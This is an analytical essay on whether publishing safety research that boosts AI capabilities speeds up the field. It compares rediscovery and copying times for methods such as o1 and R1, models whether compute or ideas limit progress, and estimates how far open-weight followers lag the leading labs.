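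According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of their paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though they conceded that the base model had been trained on whatever AI-written text was on the web. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer who refereed the paper, could not rule out distillation but thought it unnecessary, since other labs' attempts to replicate the work suggested that the published recipe was good enough by itself. That view seems better supported, and it makes R1 a real case of reconstruction, though by people who knew that a solution existed and roughly where to look.

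### Had OpenAI's rivals already found the method?

An account passed on by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that, despite these dates, reasoning models were not about to arrive anyway. A source he considers credible said that OpenAI had the improvements behind o1 for some time before releasing them. According to the source, OpenAI's employees believed that other leading companies had already worked out something similar, but those companies were well behind, so releasing o1 helped them much more than OpenAI had expected.

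This is weak evidence because it comes from one anonymous person through an intermediary, with no dates, names or documents. The phrase "for some time" could mean three months or a year. Parts of the account can be compared with other sources.

There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI had something early. *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) relayed a report in November 2023 that researchers had alerted the company's directors to a secret project. *OpenAI Project Leaked* (Romero, 2024) described the system as presumably a model for solving grade-school math, and discussed a new leak about a project code-named Strawberry, which became o1. But the AIME is much harder than grade-school math, so OpenAI may have spent those ten months developing the method rather than withholding a finished one.

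No other source confirms that employees misjudged their rivals, and one is slight evidence against it. Brown told Sequoia Capital that before the release the team wondered whether outsiders would recognise the result's significance, and was surprised at how many did. The team would have had little reason to wonder if it thought competitors already had the method. But different employees may have believed different things, and OpenAI's staff had already overestimated the danger from rivals at least once, during the nervous wait before the GPT-3 paper.

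The timing supports the claim that the release helped rivals. No comparable public model appeared during ten months of rumours, but several appeared within about four months of the o1 preview. After the release, customers could study o1's behaviour, and managers who had doubted that the approach was worth the money could see its scores. Palazzolo also reported that developers were finding it easier to catch up with OpenAI in reasoning than in ordinary language models.

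Rediscovery may have been close even though nothing appeared publicly for ten months. At Cottier's rate of 1.4 a year, a gap that long has a 31% chance of occurring. Someone may also have had the method without disclosing it, just as DeepMind kept Gopher private for a year. Greenblatt's account is plausible and fits the dates, but it is weak evidence on its own.

### The waiting times compared

| What others had to go on | Case | Wait | Main caveat |
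|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing published | GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws | 6 months (1 to 18) | One person's guess; perhaps nearer 13 months |
| Rumours only | o1's method | No public match in 10 months | Rivals may have had it in secret |
| Hobbyists' knowledge, little noticed | Chain-of-thought prompting | Up to about 20 months | One undocumented account |
| A full paper | GPT-3, better model (Gopher) | 7 months | Work had begun earlier |
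| A full paper | GPT-3, deliberate replication (OPT-175B) | 23 months | Most of it passed before the project began |
| A full paper and the model itself | DeepSeek's models | About 6 months | Rough judgement about many companies |
| A demonstration and an outline | AlphaFold 2 | About 7 months | Near match, by a leading group |
| A demonstration and a usable product | o1 | 2 months in mathematics, 4 months more broadly | Possible training on o1's answers |

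The first three rows cover rediscovery, the next three cover copying after publication, and the last two cover copying after a demonstration. The entry for DeepSeek's models comes from AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025). Many Chinese companies took only six months to roughly match the best open-weight models (models anyone can download), and some of them started building large models only after DeepSeek's success.

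o1's rivals caught up faster than GPT-3's, even though GPT-3's rivals had a paper to work from and o1's did not. By 2024 more companies had the money, chips and base models to try. The cases also differ in what counts as catching up. It is easier to date when a rival matches a fixed result than when it draws level with a leader that keeps improving, which also depends on the leader's pace. The Decoder reports that Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, blames OpenAI's mistakes for Google's success in catching up.

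Because of these differences, the most informative comparison is within a single case, before and after the news got out. Only o1 allows this comparison, and there the news seems to have made a large difference. R1, which people often cite to show that OpenAI's work was replaceable, came after o1 had demonstrated the result. For a given rediscovery time, the faster others copy a result, the more its release speeds them up. Suppose rivals would have needed another 14 months to find the method unaided, but needed only four once o1 was on sale. The release then brought their models forward by ten months. If copying had taken twelve months, the release would have brought them forward by only two.

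## Is AI progress limited by compute or by ideas?

To improve its models, a laboratory needs ideas and the compute to test them. One more idea from a published paper may change a lot if good ideas are scarce, but little if the laboratory already has more than it can test. The defence of capability side effects therefore looks stronger if compute, rather than ideas, limits progress.

This inference has a gap, because a paper usually reports a test as well as an idea. Suppose a laboratory has 100 untested ideas, one of which works, and enough compute to test 40 a year. Testing them all would take two and a half years, so if the laboratory tests them in random order, it will reach the good idea after about 15 months on average. A rival's paper that identifies the good idea saves most of that time, even though the idea was already on the laboratory's list. A shortage of compute therefore makes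 test results that require a lot of compute harder to replace, even though it makes untested suggestions easy to replace.

### A model of idea production

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI a standard model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It tracks algorithmic efficiency, *A*. If a new method halves the training compute needed for a given level of capability, *A* doubles. The speed at which *A* grows depends on what the field already knows and on the resources it puts into research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a version in which the only resource is the compute available for experiments, *E*:

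rate of increase in A = constant × A^(1−β) × E^λ

The larger β is, the faster ideas get harder to find as the field uses up the easy ones. The parameter λ describes how much extra experiments speed up progress. With λ = 1, doubling compute doubles the pace of progress, and with λ = 0.5 it raises the pace by 41%.

This is the strongest form of the compute-limited view, since it implies that hiring more researchers would achieve nothing. It also implies that if the growth rate of compute halves, that of algorithmic efficiency eventually does too. Whitfill and colleagues call the assumption contestable, and in an appendix they add human researchers as a second input.

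The equation implies that *A* reaches a given level once the field has put in a fixed total of research effort (the sum of E^λ over time). An early discovery saves some of that effort, but the same effort will take less time later, when laboratories have more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. If experimental compute grows equally fast and λ = 1, a discovery that saves a month of effort today makes a capability due in two years arrive less than two days sooner. If λ = 0.5, the capability arrives about a week sooner.

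That supports the defence, but the model assumes that one idea is about as good as another. Its equation doesn't represent individual ideas, only a quantity of efficiency that increases with more research, so it can't show that a particular method had a substitute.

### Can researchers make up for a lack of compute?

A fuller model includes research labour, *L*, alongside compute, *K*. Labour here means the thinking that goes into research, whether people or AI systems do it. Economists often combine two such inputs with a constant-elasticity function:

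Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

*Y* is the pace of progress, *a* is the weight on compute, and *r* measures how easily one input can replace the other. When *r* is negative, each input limits what the other can achieve. Economists also express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r). The inputs are complements, like cars and drivers, if σ is below 1, and substitutes, like coal and gas in power generation, if it is above 1.

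Take a = 0.5 and r = −0.5, and start with one unit of each input, so that Y = 1. If labour doubles and compute stays fixed,

Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × 2^(−0.5))^(−2) ≈ 1.37

so the pace rises by about 37%. With unlimited labour, the second term inside the brackets shrinks to zero and Y = 0.5^(−2) = 4. However many researchers join, and however clever they are, progress can't become more than four times as fast.

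| *r* | σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.37 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |

Most of the dispute about *r* concerns the right-hand side of the table, because it is about whether automated researchers could make progress accelerate again and again on a fixed stock of chips, known as a software intelligence explosion. One published idea is a much smaller addition, and for small additions *r* hardly matters as long as labour and compute are in balance. The present balance matters more than *r*. If a laboratory with r = −0.5 already had 100 units of labour for each unit of compute, doubling its labour would raise output by only about 6%.

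Estimates of *r* are poor. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed that σ = 1 for compute and scientists. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, later borrowed a figure of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which would cap the pace at about six times today's. AI research differs from manufacturing in many ways, so the 0.7 figure is only a starting point.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers and compute substitute for each other, using data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave opposite results. In one, σ was 2.6, which would mean that researchers and compute substitute easily. In the other, it was −0.1. A negative value is impossible, but this estimate is statistically compatible with zero, which would mean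 that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The answers differ because the two versions define the research input differently. Over the period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. In the first version, the input is raw computing power, which became much cheaper relative to wages. In the second, it is near-frontier experiments (those close in size to the largest training runs), which became more expensive because the largest runs grew faster than the price of computing fell.

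Suppose a company needs exactly one experiment per researcher, and an experiment costs as much as a researcher, so half its budget goes to experiments. That share rises to 90% if experiments become nine times as expensive and falls to 10% if their price drops to a ninth. A rising share of spending on compute therefore suggests that compute and researchers are complements if compute has become more expensive relative to researchers, and substitutes if it has become cheaper.

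Whitfill and Wu lean towards the second version, with modest confidence. Its weak point is that they lacked research compute figures for most years and assumed that research compute was always the same multiple of training compute as at OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. The estimate is still used because there is no better one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, cites it for the possibility that experiments are a bottleneck on progress.

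### Arguments against a hard limit

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, gives reasons to doubt that compute imposes a low ceiling. Economists' estimates of *r* in other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, but they typically rely on data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. The estimates also account for the number of workers but not for workers being smarter. In a survey that Forethought cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a laboratory were as good as its best.

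Forethought also finds the implied ceilings on progress hard to believe. With r = −0.5, trillions of superhuman researchers could speed up the field at most fourfold, even though they could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and rework every piece of software. To get past the ceiling, a company needs only one route to better models that doesn't depend on heavy computation.

Forethought's most contested argument on this question is that research needs experiments rather than compute as such, and that better algorithms let each experiment use less compute. A sceptic can reply that this helps only with experiments of a fixed size. If near-frontier experiments are the ones that matter, companies will use each efficiency gain to build larger frontier models, and the number of near-frontier experiments they can run won't rise. Forethought answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate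 from small experiments. It adds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so near-frontier experiments have been getting scarcer for a decade, but algorithmic progress has not slowed.

That last answer is weaker than it looks because it assumes that measured progress reflects a steady supply of new discoveries. If laboratories were mostly getting more out of a few old discoveries by scaling them up, the figures could keep rising while useful experiments became scarce. Forethought's best guess, an *r* between −0.2 and 0, is a judgement rather than a measurement. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cunningham and Whitfill did not find overwhelming evidence for any single bottleneck, including experiments.

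### Where the efficiency gains came from

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates from published models that algorithms became some 20,000 times more efficient in about a decade. It attributes roughly 20% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The rest seems to have come from a long series of other improvements.

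Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing modern features from a small Transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions would have given 21.7, so the effects of some improvements evidently overlap.

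The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was 7.9-fold at one level of accuracy and 29-fold at a higher one, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate it to 352-fold at the training budgets of 2023. A second change also paid off mainly in large models. The scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020 had recommended too little data for a model of a given size, and DeepMind's Chinchilla paper corrected the balance in 2022. By 2023 this correction was worth a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted came to about 2.6:

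352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. This is very different from Ho's result, though the calculation depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of the compute budgets they are supposed to describe. The study also leaves out everything since 2023, including the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models.

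Better data may also drive AI progress. Beren Millidge argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that people had mistaken improvements in training data for improvements in algorithms. Patel and Han (2026) tested this claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public recipe and one public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with every combination. At their largest training budget, newer data improved efficiency by a factor of 12 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7.

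The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Patel and Han began in 2019, when the Transformer was already standard, so their results can't include the effect of its introduction. They also think newer recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which can't be seen in small models, and that careful data selection may matter less for large models. Epoch AI concludes that both data and scale-dependent changes were important, but it could not reconcile the numbers. Its best guess is that overall efficiency, including gains from post-training, improves tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

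Much safety research falls outside these measurements. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, lists RLHF among the changes that can't sensibly be expressed as compute savings, because they alter what people can do with a model. The results therefore apply to such methods only by analogy.

### A small idea and a large one

The essay quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that every frontier company regularly finds efficiency gains, often of about 1.2-fold, sometimes of about twofold and occasionally of about tenfold. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a 1.2-fold gain equals about one month of progress, a twofold gain less than four months and a tenfold gain a year. At Ho's slower pace of threefold a year, the same gains equal two months, nearly eight months and just over two years.

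These figures describe how far ahead the field is during the period when it would otherwise have lacked the method. They don't add up month after month. Once somebody else would have found the method, most of the lead disappears, leaving only the research effort that others were spared. The basic estimate in the first section, which multiplies bring-forward time by a share of progress, suits a method that speeds up later research. It will usually be too high for a one-off saving in compute.

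The replaceability defence is close to its strongest for a small improvement to training that needs few resources. Laboratories routinely find such improvements, the gains overlap, and a company that misses one can often get some of the benefit from another. If the company has a backlog of similar ideas, a paper that adds one more mainly changes the order in which it tests them.

For a rare, large idea, proof that it works may be scarcer than the idea itself. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such an idea can look modest in small models, so that nobody recognises its importance without spending heavily. Epoch AI suggests that RLHF and reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, although people had the ideas, or could have had them, at that stage. A laboratory might have such an idea for years, try it once on a small model and drop it. Epoch AI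 also quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the opposite problem, that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

Growth in compute gradually removes this obstacle. If the largest training runs grow 4.1-fold a year, a test that takes 10% of the largest run's compute today will take only 0.6% in two years, and more laboratories will be able to run it. The Chinchilla correction is consistent with this. OpenAI's mistaken advice went uncorrected for two years, but the February 2026 essay suggests that the mistake did little harm until models became very large, and that DeepMind found it fairly soon after that. One case can't establish a rate, but it suggests that an idea that helps only at large scale becomes more replaceable as the field approaches that scale.

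Chain-of-thought prompting spread slowly even though it took little compute to test. If Conjecture's account is right, the laboratories had enough compute but either lacked the idea or didn't see that it was worth an afternoon's work. A general shortage of compute is therefore weak evidence about the replaceability of an idea that takes almost no compute to test.

### AI systems that choose experiments

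A laboratory with more ideas than it can test can get more from its compute by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems do this on eight open-ended research problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The system under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments. Each attempt had 40 hours of compute on one high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a problem, and the AI systems were compared with the best human attempt at each problem.

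The score is a ratio of compute. If the best expert reached a result after 20 hours of computing and the AI system reached it after 10, the system scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading score has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

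In the example of the laboratory with 100 ideas, a 2.3-fold gain in efficiency would cut the average wait for the good idea from 15 months to about six and a half. A paper that identified it would then save less than half as much time. The low price also lets more companies do the search. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in training data look like things automated researchers could find simply by trying alternatives. Such improvements are probably becoming more replaceable very quickly.

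The case is weaker for unusual ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions, and none contained a component that was missing from the existing literature. A search through about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs found none either. The human experts' submissions also contained no new components, so this doesn't show that human researchers have an advantage. The problems may not have required any. While the systems' efficiency has risen sharply, the quality of their final results still doubles only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

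Jaffe and Sherburn also gave every participant a problem and, in the main test, a clear way to score progress. When they withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, but the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems. They did not test the choice of problem, which was what delayed Benedictus in making use of his flask.

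Anthropic has some evidence on that skill from a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, where the task is to pick the better proposal in each pair. It estimates that experienced researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Its best-scoring model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That result predates Opus 5.5, and agreeing with experts is not the same as being right, but it gives little reason to expect AI systems to notice a question that everyone else has overlooked. If most laboratories rely on the same few models, they may also start to overlook the same questions.

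Faster research also means that each month brings more progress. If AI systems halve the time to rediscovery and double the pace of progress, an early discovery still moves the field forward by as much as before. And if better AI speeds up research enough, an early gain could lead to further and faster gains, which is what Conjecture fears. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on a standard index of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more compute or staff. They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9% and rising, but they left out research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn find that including it could push a fully automated laboratory over the threshold much more easily than one that still spends a third of its research budget on people.

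### How well each view is supported

There is good evidence that compute limits incremental improvements to training, which companies find routinely and AI systems now find at low cost. The stronger claim, that compute sets a hard ceiling on the pace of research, depends on estimates that reverse when an experiment is defined differently. The evidence that ideas are scarce is less systematic and comes mostly from a few cases, but those include the Transformer, which may account for most of the efficiency gained in a decade, and a prompting trick that took almost no compute to try.

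Someone who defends a capability side effect by arguing that laboratories have more ideas than compute must therefore also show that someone else already had the idea, or one that would have done the same job, and that the published work didn't save the laboratories an expensive test.

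## Do leading labs or their followers gain more from published research?

A published method is available to every laboratory, but a laboratory that already has it gains nothing. Publication can therefore advance the frontier, so that the most capable models improve sooner. It can also narrow the gap between leading companies and followers, the developers that reach a level of capability after a leading company has shown it.

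Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader, and a paper describes a method worth one month of progress. If neither company had the method and both adopt it equally fast, both move ahead by a month and the gap stays at six months. If the leader was already using it privately, only the follower moves ahead and the gap shrinks to five months. If the method works only in models too large for the follower to train, only the leader moves ahead and the gap grows to seven months.

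When safety researchers at a leading company find a method that also improves capabilities, their employer can use it to build more capable models whether or not they publish. Publishing mostly helps rivals, so it may have narrowed their gap with the leading labs even if those labs already had the idea.

Some evidence suggests that openness advances the frontier itself. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) compares phases in which participants could see the best solutions so far with phases in which those solutions were hidden. The open phases produced about 2.3 times as many new records over the same interval. But any improvement counts as a record, however small, and the paper attributes the difference to openness speeding up small refinements. We can infer little from this result about papers that reveal nothing new to the leader.

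### Three ways to keep up with a tenth of the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how a developer with much less compute might stay competitive by inventing better methods, copying the leader's, or training on the output of the leader's models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, because a method that halves the compute both of them need leaves a tenfold difference unchanged.

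A shortage of compute may encourage invention. It forces a company to be economical, and a company with small training runs loses less when an unusual design fails. DeepSeek, a follower with less compute than the leaders, invented the group-comparison procedure that it later used to train R1. But Epoch AI suspects that the leaders have the advantage in invention, if anyone does. They can run more experiments, and some methods save more compute in larger models. They can also pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of compute, produced modern Transformer-based language models, the scaling laws and the first reasoning models.

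Copying spares a follower some failed experiments. Followers learn about a leader's methods through gossip, by hiring its researchers and by reconstructing the methods from public information, and the leader's success shows them that the effort is worthwhile. But even a follower that knew exactly what the leader had done would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has evidently not removed most of their research costs. Leaders also copy, by reading academic papers, studying open-weight models and hiring people from universities and smaller companies.

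A well-funded rival may also copy faster than a poor one. Epoch AI relays a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. DeepSeek released R1 four months after that announcement. The comparison is loose because the two-week figure is for an internal result and the four-month figure is for a finished product.

Epoch AI's conclusion that copying doesn't clearly favour followers is about the whole flow of ideas between companies, and a single paper can be much more one-sided. If a leader publishes a method it has used for a year, followers can learn from the paper but the leader can't. If the method halves the compute needed, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can now do what previously took a fifth of the leader's compute.

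Epoch AI expects distillation, or training on a rival model's answers, to help followers most, because the leader has no better model to learn from. Distillation also takes little data. About 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) were enough to pass on much of R1's ability to smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from conversations with Anthropic's Claude.

The results depend on the size of the model being trained. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics exam, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do better on the tests their developers targeted than on other work, and they still need their own reinforcement learning for many kinds of reasoning. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold. Interconnects' *My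 bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise treats distillation as a help to Chinese companies but not the deciding factor.

A follower can distill a leader's model without any research paper, using only access to the product that the leader sells. Distillation is the source of help that most favors followers over leaders, and it would still be available if safety researchers published nothing, unless the leaders also restricted their customers.

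### What open code was worth to two followers

Published work also helps some followers much more than others. In the case studies of GPT-3's imitators, Cottier estimated how much sooner two of them would have finished their models if OpenAI had released its training code. EleutherAI, the volunteer collective, would have finished its 20-billion-parameter model two months earlier (90% interval of one to six months). Meta would have finished OPT-175B only two weeks earlier (interval of one to six weeks).

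Cottier attributes the difference to Meta's larger and more experienced staff. Most of EleutherAI's contributors also worked far less than full time, so the same amount of saved work would come to more months. EleutherAI's project ran for about 14 months and Meta's logbook covers about 11 weeks, so the estimated saving from open code is roughly a sixth of the work for each. The weaker team's saving is longer because its project was slower, and the estimates don't show that it would have gained more in proportion.

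The two months would not have brought EleutherAI close to the frontier either. It lacked chips, and its model was about a ninth the size of GPT-3. Cottier was 90% confident that code released after a long delay speeds up the top developers' later models by no more than a month, because those developers have private code that does the same job. Cottier made an exception for code with a large efficiency gain that is new even to them.

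A safety method can help either leading labs or their followers more. A tidy software library for a known technique saves a small team months of work but saves a large company very little. A new technique with a convincing test can help the large company more, because it has the compute to use the technique in bigger models.

### How far behind are the followers?

Most measurements compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, which outsiders can use only through their developers' services. Estimates of the gap for the past year or so range from about three to ten months.

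| Measurement | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, capability index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, capability index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, public ones | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, private ones | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

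Epoch AI's capability index combines many benchmarks into one score. For the period from 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models took to reach each score that closed models had reached. The average was 3.5 months, which Epoch AI reported as around three, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied a great deal and briefly closed in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model.

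Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones in early 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. To judge significance, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores. An open-weight model had caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these samples. The average gap was four months by this test, and six months when the open-weight model had to score higher outright.

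The comparison of 17 benchmarks used a simpler procedure. It set a series of scores on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model an open-weight model reached each score. The lag was almost twice as long on the private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't download, as on the public ones. One likely reason is that developers of open-weight models tune them to the public tests or fail to keep the questions out of the training data. But the lag on private benchmarks could also be overestimated. To protect their questions, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, where faulty settings can lower the scores.

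*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the three-month figure for December, counting back to the first day on which a public closed model had at least the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before the December measurement. When Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. It then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. A lag measured at release is therefore shorter than one averaged over the calendar. The lag was longer for American open-weight models, the best of which, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

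Followers lag further behind in some skills than in others. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between closed models from March and April that scored 157 and 162. That put it six to seven months behind, though some of the scores rest on only a few tests. Earlier in the year, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two open-weight models AISI tested, was four months behind on short, separate tasks and nearly seven behind on long simulated attacks.

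All of these figures measure the gap from the date a closed model becomes public. If the leader had an equally good model in private for three months before that, the true gap is three months longer. The higher estimates are probably the better guide to what a leader stands to lose by publishing, because they are less exposed to training for the test and still leave out this private lead.

### Does a steady gap show that publication works?

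Open-weight developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite having much less compute, which Interconnects calls surprising. Published research is one of several possible explanations for this steady gap.

The economist Li Gan offers a useful way to separate them. In the model described by Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader:

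follower's progress = own research + δ × gap

Here δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. A large gap leaves more to learn, so the follower speeds up. The gap stops changing when

gap = (leader's speed − speed of follower's own research) ÷ δ

In early 2026, the average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, or four months, so the leader was gaining about 2 points a month. If followers gained 1.2 points a month from their own research and δ was 0.1, the gap would settle at 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8 points. But followers that learned nothing from the leader and gained 2 points a month on their own would also stay 8 points behind.

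These two cases look identical until the flow of knowledge changes. If papers supplied half of the diffusion in the first case and then stopped, the gap would gradually widen to 16 points, or eight months. In the second case, the gap would not change. The other half of the diffusion in the first case would still come from distillation, staff changes and the example set by the leader's products. DeepSeek, for example, built R1 without a published account of o1's method.

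Nor does the size of the gap show whether followers have good methods. Imagine a follower that always has the same methods as the leader and a tenth of its compute. It is behind by however long it takes growth in compute and efficiency to make up a factor of ten. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and efficiency tenfold, the two together grow 41-fold a year, and the lag is

log 10 ÷ log 41 ≈ 0.62 years

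or about seven and a half months. A measured gap of four months would then mean that followers use compute nearly three times as efficiently as leaders, perhaps thanks to distillation. A gap of nine months would mean that they use it less efficiently. The benchmark one chooses therefore decides the answer, and so does the growth rate: over Epoch AI's range for efficiency gains, from twofold to fiftyfold a year, the expected lag runs from 13 months down to five.

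### How fast does catching up get cheaper?

The compute a follower needs can fall quickly even while its lag stays the same. One analysis of models released between 2023 and 2025 measured how fast the smallest amount of training compute yet used to reach each level of capability fell. It fell 16-fold or 57-fold a year, depending on how the results were averaged. At the lower rate, a model that needed 10,000 chips would need 625 of the same chips a year later. Both rates are far faster than the threefold annual gain that Ho and colleagues had found for pre-training.

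A critic objected that the result depended on a few inefficient models, especially Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. A competent successor to such a model looks like a large gain in efficiency. When the analyst recalculated without those two models, the higher estimate fell to 44-fold and the lower one stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that this specific objection had failed.

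The rate is still very uncertain. Estimates for individual levels of capability ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. Newer models may be better tuned to the tests, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. The analyst's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The critic, who also thought threefold too low, forecast a fall of about 13-fold for one level over the following year. A rate above tenfold is therefore plausible, but it applies to catching up and includes whatever followers gain from distillation, so it doesn't measure how fast new ideas move the frontier.

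### A shorter lead and more competitors

A leader can slow down alone for safety reasons only while its lead lasts. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely, because diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start and fades as the gap closes. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the exact numbers are less informative than the general pattern that a follower that depends on the leader slows down when the leader does. But universities and other companies would keep publishing during such a pause, so the help from their papers would not fade in the same way.

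A lead also gives other people time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 offered similar abilities about five months later, and that simple techniques defeated its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. If published research had brought GLM-5.3 forward by a month, the defenders would have lost about a fifth of their head start.

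The leading closed companies are much closer to each other than to the open-weight developers. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026 the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied at 169 on Epoch AI's capability index, and Google's best model scored 166. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a measurable lead over the other, so helping a company six months behind would not have shortened such a lead, though it could still have added a competitor.

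If no company had a lead it could give up, the companies would have to slow down together. If each independently had a 90% chance of agreeing to a pause, two companies would both agree 81% of the time, but six would all agree only 53% of the time. Open-weight models would make a pause harder still, because a developer that agrees to stop can't withdraw models people have already downloaded.

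## Does the attention a paper draws matter more than its content?

A company that already knows a method learns nothing technical from a paper about it, but the paper may still change the company's plans. Its engineers may see for the first time that the method works in a large model. If somebody sells a product based on the method, the company's managers see that customers will pay for it. Once a respected laboratory has published work on the method, a researcher can spend a year on the subject without looking foolish.

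Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls this danger an attention hazard. Pointing people to an especially powerful idea or piece of data can add to the risk even if it was already public. Bostrom mostly has enemies in mind. There are countless ways to do harm, so an enemy has to search for the effective ones, and a public debate about defence against viruses suggests where to look. AI companies have a similar search problem, though they aren't looking for ways to do harm. A laboratory with a hundred untested ideas will probably start with the one that has just worked for a famous rival.

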